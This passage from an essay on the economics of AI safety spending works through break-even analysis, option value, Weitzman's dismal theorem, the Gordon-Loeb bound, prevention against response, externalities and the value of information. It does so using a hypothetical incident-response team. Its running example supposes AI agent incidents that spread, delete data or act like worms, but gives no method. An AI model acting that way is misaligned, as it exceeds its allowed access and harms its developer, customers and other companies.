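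Waiting is also worth more when only one of the two mistakes is reversible, as when the developer can dismiss a duty team after a year but can't recover deleted data. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that keeping an option open has value in itself if better information will arrive later.

The need for caution doesn't justify every precaution. Some precautions do permanent damage themselves, as shutting down a power grid could, and caution is then a reason both for and against taking them. It also doesn't determine how much to spend.

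Fear of ruin can justify paying more than the expected loss. Suppose a company is worth $60 million and considers losing half of its wealth equally bad whatever it starts with, which economists call logarithmic utility. A $51.2 million incident would leave it with $8.8 million, and the duty team would break even at one incident in 22 years instead of one in ten. If the company were worth only $51.2 million, the incident would leave it with nothing. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the company would give up nearly everything it owned to avoid any chance of the incident, however small.

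Martin Weitzman (2009) found the same problem in the economics of climate change. Scientists have limited data on how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide, so they can't rule out extreme warming, and the distribution of possible warming is heavy-tailed. In the worst cases, people would have almost nothing left, and each remaining dollar would be enormously valuable. If that value rises faster than the probability of such outcomes falls, the expected loss is infinite. Weitzman called this the "dismal theorem". He concluded that the result of a cost-benefit analysis may depend mostly on how the analyst limits the worst case, not that society should spend everything it has on the climate.

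The argument seems to fit AI well, since the data are even thinner and some of the possible losses are as large. But it can justify almost any expense. Suppose there is a 1 in a million chance each year that the duty team would prevent $100 trillion of harm, a little less than the world's yearly output. That chance alone is worth $100 million a year, 20 times what the team costs. If the chance is 1 in a billion, it is worth $100,000 a year. Nobody can tell which of these probabilities is closer to the truth, and supporters of any other safety measure could also claim a 1 in a million chance of preventing the same harm.

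William Nordhaus objected that the theorem requires people to place an unlimited value on avoiding the worst outcome, although they accept small risks of death every day for modest benefits. Robert Pindyck added that society faces several possible catastrophes and can't give up most of its income to avoid each one. These objections refute the claim that any amount of spending is justified, but the analyst still has to choose a limit on the worst loss, as with the heavy-tailed losses from ordinary incidents.

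In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, counting only people now alive, already supports spending much more than governments do. Some longtermists, who give great weight to the distant future, argue that extinction would prevent vast numbers of good lives. Shulman and Thornley reject this argument as a guide to policy because it, too, would justify far too much. Governments would have to impose extreme costs on people today for minuscule reductions in risk, which voters wouldn't accept.

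Shulman and Thornley start from estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord for the next century: 10% for an AI catastrophe, 3% for an engineered pandemic and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. Together these imply about a 1% chance that an average American will die in such a catastrophe in the next decade. They call the AI estimates the most speculative, but point out that the figures needn't be accurate, because the risk often only has to exceed some low value.

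This is break-even reasoning on a national scale. If each of 340 million lives is valued at $10 million, a $100 billion programme against all three dangers pays for itself by removing 0.3% of the total risk. If Ord's figure for AI is ten times too high, the total risk only halves, and the programme must remove 0.6% of it to break even. The conclusion depends much more on whether the programme works at all than on the size of the risk.

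### Two estimates of how much to spend

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) finds that spending at least 1% of US GDP a year on reducing the risk from AI is worthwhile in most of the model's scenarios, even if future generations are given no weight. Gilson gives the amount as more than $310 billion.

Jones would pay $100,000 to remove a 1% risk of one death, which is more than a year of US output per person. If the danger is spread over two decades, this could justify spending about 5% of GDP a year, depending on how effective the spending is. Jones compares this with the COVID-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

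The pandemic shows that a country will make such a sacrifice, but not that the sacrifice was the right size, and Jones doesn't rely on it having been. The value per life is a weaker part of the argument, because people can't keep paying at the rate they accept for small risks once the total approaches their whole income.

Jones also ran 10 million simulations that varied the size and timing of the risk and the effectiveness of spending. The best amount was slightly more than 8% of GDP, but in about a third of cases it was zero, because the risk was negligible or the spending achieved nothing. If the 8% is an average over all the simulations, the other two-thirds average about 12%. So a government that spends 8% would spend far too much in some cases and too little in many others.

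Break-even analysis makes the 1% figure easier to judge. If the lives of 340 million people are valued at $10 million each, spending $310 billion in a year breaks even when it lowers everyone's risk of death by about 1 in 11,000. Someone who thinks AI could kill everybody may find a reduction of that size plausible, but still has to show that the money would achieve it. Jones's total also covers every way of reducing existential risk, so a developer can't use it to decide how much of its own budget to spend on faster response.

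For a company's security budget, the best-known limit comes from Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb (2002). They found that a company should generally spend no more than about 37% of its expected loss on protecting a set of information. A simple version of their model shows where the number comes from. Suppose the expected yearly loss is H, and spending z lowers it to H·e^(−kz), where k measures how effective the spending is. The company wants to minimise the remaining loss plus the spending:

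H·e^(−kz) + z

The minimum is at z = ln(kH)/k. As a share of the expected loss, this is ln(kH)/(kH), which is never more than 1/e, or about 37%. The company should spend little if the spending is very ineffective, because it achieves little, and also if it is very effective, because a small amount is enough.

The limit holds only if the company cares about the average loss rather than about ruin, counts only its own losses, and gets diminishing returns from the first dollar. Gordon and Loeb proved it for two families of curves. Jan Willemson later constructed a curve that met their general conditions but required spending up to 50%, and showed that slightly looser conditions allow almost 100%. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) extends the model to spending on controlling AI agents' actions.

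With the Jeffreys mean and harm that doubles every 8 hours, the developer's expected loss is $8.5 million a year, and 37% of that is $3.1 million. The duty team costs more than that, at $5 million, but is still better than doing nothing. This is possible because Gordon and Loeb assume that a company can buy protection in any amount, and here the developer might have to buy the whole team or nothing. But when a measure costs more than 37% of the expected loss, it is worth looking for a cheaper one. In this case, the officer prevents three-quarters of the loss for $1 million.

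### Prevention and response

Money spent on preventing incidents makes a fast response less valuable, because the team has fewer incidents to respond to. Suppose a stronger sandbox would prevent 60% of incidents for $2 million a year. With the same rate and growth as before, the yearly figures in millions of dollars are:

| Measure | Harm avoided | Cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox only | 5.1 | 2 | 3.1 |
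| Duty team only | 8.5 | 5 | 3.5 |
| Both | 8.5 | 7 | 1.5 |

Either measure is worth buying on its own, but not if the developer already has the other. If two departments evaluated the measures separately, their estimates of avoided harm would add up to $13.6 million, although there was only $8.5 million of harm to avoid.

Prevention lowers the response team's value much less when it works mainly against slow incidents. If half of all incidents double every 24 hours and the other half every 8 hours, a safeguard that stopped all of the slow ones would halve the incident rate but lower the team's value by only about 1%. Before cutting the response budget because incidents have become rarer, the developer therefore has to check which ones have stopped.

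Prevention is also unlikely to eliminate incidents. Jackson draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that some accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose parts depend closely on each other, because nobody can foresee all the ways that failures will interact. This is a reason to keep some capacity to respond. But such systems also leave little time to notice and correct an error, so a team that needs 12 hours may be too slow for the accidents that prevention misses.

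A team that serves against many kinds of incident can be worth buying when no single kind would justify it. Suppose the developer expects these incidents:

| Kind of incident | Yearly rate | Saving per incident | Harm avoided per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreading, doubling every 8 hours | 0.07 | $51 million | $3.6 million |
| Deletion of data | 0.2 | $4.0 million | $0.8 million |
| Outage | 0.2 | $3.0 million | $0.6 million |
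| Theft of records | 0.1 | $1.35 million | $0.1 million |

The team avoids $5.1 million of harm a year, just enough to cover its cost. Even the harm it avoids from spreading incidents would not cover that cost alone. A filter that blocks one method of spreading can reduce only the harm in the first row.

But the developer shouldn't keep adding kinds of incident just to reach the total it wants. The clean record limits the plausible rate of all serious incidents combined to about one a year, so a long list of separately plausible rates can add up to an implausible total. These four add up to 0.57 a year, which gives an 18% chance of three clean years.

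### Harm that falls on other people

A company that counts only its own losses will undervalue speed. Suppose the duty team prevents $51 million in losses per incident, of which the company would bear a fifth and customers and other companies the rest. The team then breaks even for the company at one incident every two years, but for society as a whole it still breaks even at one every ten. At the Jeffreys mean of one every six years, the company would turn down a team that is worth more to society than it costs.

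When companies depend on each other, they may not act even to prevent losses they would bear themselves. Jackson quotes earlier research on infrastructure, which found that a company may decide not to protect itself because other companies' failures could harm it anyway. If half of the worms that reach a developer start elsewhere and its own duty team can't stop those, the team saves half as much and its break-even rate doubles. The same research suggests that companies form coalitions and agree to reduce their shared risks.

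Governments can also make delay expensive. According to Rep. Lieu's office, a bill introduced in the US House in July 2026 would require covered AI companies to be able to shut down their models. Companies that broke the rules could pay up to $2 million a day, and those that disobeyed an emergency shutdown order up to $20 million a day. At the higher rate, 60 hours of delay would cost $50 million, about as much as the harm the team prevents in the fast-spreading case. But that penalty starts only when the government issues an order, so it encourages companies to prepare to stop a model quickly much more than it encourages them to detect problems early.

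### Which unknown to study first

Research is worth paying for only if its result could change the decision. The most the developer should pay to learn something is the difference between the expected value of its best choice now and the expected value if it could learn the answer before choosing.

Suppose harm is equally likely to double every 8 or every 24 hours, the mean rate is 0.17, and the only choice is between the full team and nothing. The team avoids an expected $4.3 million a year, which is less than it costs, so the developer turns it down. If the developer first learned that harm doubles every 8 hours, it would hire the team and gain $3.5 million a year, but if it learned that harm doubles every 24 hours, it would still turn the team down. Since the two cases are equally likely, the information is worth about $1.7 million a year.

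| Unknown | Value of knowing it exactly | How the developer could learn it |
|---|---|---|
| Incident rate | $1.9 million a year | Decades of records |
| Doubling time | $1.7 million a year | Tests in a closed system |
| Team's cost, if between $4.5 million and $5.5 million | Nothing | Quotes from suppliers |

Knowing the rate would be worth slightly more than knowing the doubling time, but the developer can learn the rate only by waiting. There is an 87% chance that another year would bring no incident, in which case the mean rate would fall from 0.17 to 0.125 and the developer would still turn the team down. If an incident did occur, the developer would learn something important, but it would also suffer the harm it was trying to avoid. The doubling time is much better suited to study. A test that gave the right answer 80% of the time would be worth $0.9 million a year, probably far more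 than the cost of running an agent on a copy of the network for a few weeks.

If the developer can also hire the officer for $1 million, the value of the same test drops to about $0.5 million a year, even if the test is always right. Hiring the officer is worthwhile on average without any test, so the result matters only if it shows that harm grows slowly and the developer can save the $1 million. Before paying for research, the developer should check whether a cheap measure would be worth buying whatever the research found.
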